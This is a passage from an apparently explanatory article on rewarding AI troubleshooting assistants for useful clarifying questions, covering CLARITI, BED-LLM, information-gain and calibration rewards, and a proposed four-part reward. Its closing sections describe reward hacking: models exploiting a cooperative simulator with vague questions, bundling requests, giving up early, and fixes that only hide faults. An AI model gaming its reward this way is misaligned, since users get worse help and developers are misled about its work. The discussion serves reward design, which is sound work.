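| Nobody, but with the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI solved only three more reports than GPT-5, now an old model, so their success rates are effectively equal. CLARITI's clearer advantage is that it asked about 41% fewer questions. It asked about error information in 26.4% of its questions, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5. Vijayvargiya and colleagues say that CLARITI reached 88% of the success rate achieved with full reports, but the agent reached 54% of that rate without asking anything. CLARITI's questions recovered 75% of the drop in success caused by missing information.

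Without the answerability reward, almost all of the gain disappeared. The agent still did slightly better than with no questions, so the result shows only that unanswerable questions were nearly useless. It doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that such questions do harm by cluttering the agent's instructions. Even the full version of CLARITI scored only 0.373 for answerability, on a scale where 1 means the full report answered every question.

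In one case, a user complained of unwanted spaces in a PDF. CLARITI asked for a screenshot, a short example that reproduced the fault and the software versions. GPT-5 asked the user, among other things, to check whether the spaces were explicit characters or stretchable spacing in the typesetting code, which a typical user wouldn't know how to do. In another case, CLARITI asked nothing, while GPT-5's questions were all unanswerable. But CLARITI did worse than GPT-5 at identifying missing information that only someone who understood the code would notice.

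CLARITI asks all its questions at once, before any work begins. So it can't use one answer to choose the next question the way the nightly job's assistant does when it checks the unit before requesting the port test.

### Rewarding information gain

Another way to score a question is by how much its answer reduces uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy:

H = the sum, over all causes, of p × log₂(1/p)

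A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has 0. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) defines information gain as the entropy before an observation minus the entropy after it. The assistant doesn't know the answer in advance, so it can only calculate an expected gain, averaged over the possible answers.

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, used expected information gain to choose questions during a conversation, without any training. The language model lists possible solutions and discards those that conflict with earlier answers. It then proposes several questions, and the software estimates the expected gain of each:

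expected information gain = entropy of the answer − average entropy of the answer once the solution is known

The second term lowers the score of questions whose answers would be unpredictable anyway. In an example about guessing a famous person, "Is this person European?" scores 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80. Asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal scores 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01, because even someone who knew who the person was could hardly predict the answer.

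In the game 20 Questions, this method raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points compared with simply prompting the model to ask. With GPT-4o, the success rate for animals rose from 45% to 93%. GPT-4o reached 70% when it chose by its own judgement from the same kind of candidate questions, and only 25% without the step that discards conflicting solutions. These models are old, but the results show that calculating a question's value can work much better than asking a model which question seems best.

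Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, used a related quantity as a training reward. They trained a small model to watch an agent handle customer requests in τ-bench and decide when to ask the customer something. During training, the software knows the customer's true goal and measures how probable the model finds it:

reward = average log-probability of the goal after the answer − average log-probability before the question

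The average is over the words and word fragments in the description of the goal. Asking nothing earns zero. In one example, a customer wanted to exchange trainers. Asking them to confirm the exchange earned −0.05, because the answer added nothing new. Asking how they wanted to pay revealed a gift card number and earned 0.65, so the fragments of the goal became nearly twice as probable on average.

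Across five agents, average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%. The small model asked 1.2 questions per task, and the total number of steps rose by only 0.3. The gain was larger on airline tasks, which were not in the small model's training data, but with only 50 of these tasks, that gain amounts to fewer than three extra successes per agent.

Deng and colleagues also tried rewarding one of the agents based on a language model's judgment of each question's quality. The agent's success rate on the airline tasks was 14.3% without any questions, 8.0% with this reward, and 17.3% with the information-gain reward. Rewarding questions that look good can therefore fail in much the same way as rating single replies.

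### An informative question that wastes time

Information gain suits 20 Questions because every question costs one turn and every wrong guess is equally wrong. Repairs differ in both respects. In the nightly job, suppose that finding out whether the unit is wrong takes 3 minutes, as long as the port test, and that both give reliable answers. The expected information gain is then just the entropy of the answer:

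Unit question: 0.45 × log₂(1/0.45) + 0.55 × log₂(1/0.55) = 0.99 bits

Port test: 0.35 × log₂(1/0.35) + 0.65 × log₂(1/0.65) = 0.93 bits

An assistant that maximises information gain would ask about the unit. The expected repair times favour the port test:

Unit question: 3 + 0.45 × 5 + 0.55 × 20 + 0.20 × 40 = 24.25 minutes

Port test: 3 + 0.35 × 20 + 0.65 × 5 + 0.20 × 40 = 21.25 minutes

Trying the fixes without asking anything takes 24 minutes, so the more informative question makes the repair slightly slower. That question divides the causes almost evenly, but it only prevents a 5-minute fix that wouldn't have worked, while the port test can prevent 20 minutes of unnecessary work on the firewall.

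The number of bits doesn't depend on the repair times. If a wrong correction wasted 25 minutes, as in the earlier example of a stuck job, the unit question would save 13.75 minutes instead of 2.75, not counting the time it takes to ask, but it would still yield 0.99 bits.

Unreliable answers reduce a test's expected information gain, but may not reduce it enough to show that the test isn't worth running. If one user in five runs the port test on the wrong machine, the expected gain falls from 0.93 to 0.60 bits. The test still looks useful by that measure, although it raises the average repair time to 24.4 minutes.

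Training that rewards calibrated confidence has a similar weakness. One such reward gives the assistant 1 point for a correct diagnosis and subtracts the squared difference between its stated confidence and the outcome, a form of the Brier score. If the true probability is p and the assistant states q, the expected reward is:

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

The assistant scores best on average when its stated confidence, q, equals its probability of being right, p. If it has a 45% chance of being right about the misread unit, it scores an average of 0.45² = 0.20 by stating 45% confidence and −0.10 by claiming certainty. Calibration training can work. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* reported that, after such training, most of a model's remaining errors were low-confidence ones.

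This reward also encourages the assistant to gather evidence, because p² rises as the diagnosis becomes more certain. But it doesn't account for the time needed to get the evidence or make the repairs. An honest assistant would earn 0.67 on average after the unit question and 0.66 after the port test, so the reward slightly favours the slower plan.

### A reward in four parts

A reward for troubleshooting could count the outcome and its costs directly. The following formula is a proposal that nobody has tested:

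reward = 120 × R − T − D − 10 × B

- R is 1 if the system works at the end and 0 if it doesn't.
- T is the time the user spends on questions, tests and repairs, in minutes.
- D is any further time needed to undo damage from wrong fixes.
- B is the Brier score of the probabilities in the assistant's first list of causes.

The numbers 120 and 10 are judgements. The first treats a repair as worth two hours of the user's time. If every plan for the nightly job ends in a repair and does no damage, the average rewards are:

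| Plan | User's time | Penalty for the first list | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit question first | 24.25 | 6.35 | 89.40 |
| Repairs only | 24.00 | 6.35 | 89.65 |
| Port test first | 21.25 | 6.35 | 92.40 |

The penalty is the same for each plan because the assistant states its first list before it asks anything. If developers instead scored the list just before the first repair, the assistant would earn about 3.6 extra points for requesting the port test, because the result would make the list more certain. It would then gain from requesting the test even if the test took nine minutes, although the test saves the user only 5.75 minutes. To train calibration later in a conversation, developers could use recorded conversations that stop at fixed points, where the assistant can't improve its score by asking more.

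Models in training tend to exploit any gap between what a reward measures and what its designers wanted. An assistant that asked questions endlessly would lose a point for every minute of the user's time and never earn the 120 points. The formula has to penalize minutes rather than questions, because a penalty per question would encourage the assistant to combine several requests into one. GPT-5 nano already did this in the PDF case, where it asked for the commands, the build steps and any custom scripts in a single question.

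The assistant might also learn to give up too early. If a repair were worth only 30 points, the assistant would score higher by abandoning the user than by recommending the 40-minute database repair. A repair by an administrator should also count as a success, with the administrator's time counted against the score, so that the assistant has a reason to hand over cases it can't solve.

An assistant could also list every cause it can think of. Twenty causes at 5% each would have a Brier score of 0.95 if one of them was right, compared with an expected 0.635 for the honest list. The assistant would lose about 3 points, and the user would spend time reading the list. However, giving each of the three real candidates one third would lose it only 0.3 points, which is probably too little to teach it to estimate carefully. Developers could increase the weight on the first list without encouraging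 needless questions, since later questions can't change that list's score.

Some fixes only hide the fault. For example, removing the time limit would stop the timeout message, but the firewall would still leave the job waiting forever. A fix should therefore count as successful only if each of the day's sales appears in the database exactly once after the next scheduled run. Developers should block actions that could permanently destroy data, because no amount of repair time would undo the damage.

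The hardest problem to prevent is an assistant learning to suit a simulated user. In early experiments by Deng and colleagues, a model learned to keep asking whether the customer had anything to add, because the cooperative simulator revealed the next part of its goal after each vague question. They then trained with a stricter simulator that answered such questions with "No, that's all." This stopped the repeated questioning, but it could also teach a model to avoid broad questions that real people answer well, such as whether anything changed yesterday.

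The four-part reward has the same weakness, because the simulator determines how long each step takes and what the user reports. If simulated users always ran the port test on the right machine, the assistant would learn to skip the one-minute check of the machine's name. That check would still save time with real users if one in five picked the wrong machine. Developers could reduce this risk by making simulated users err at the rates measured in real support calls, then testing the trained assistant with people.
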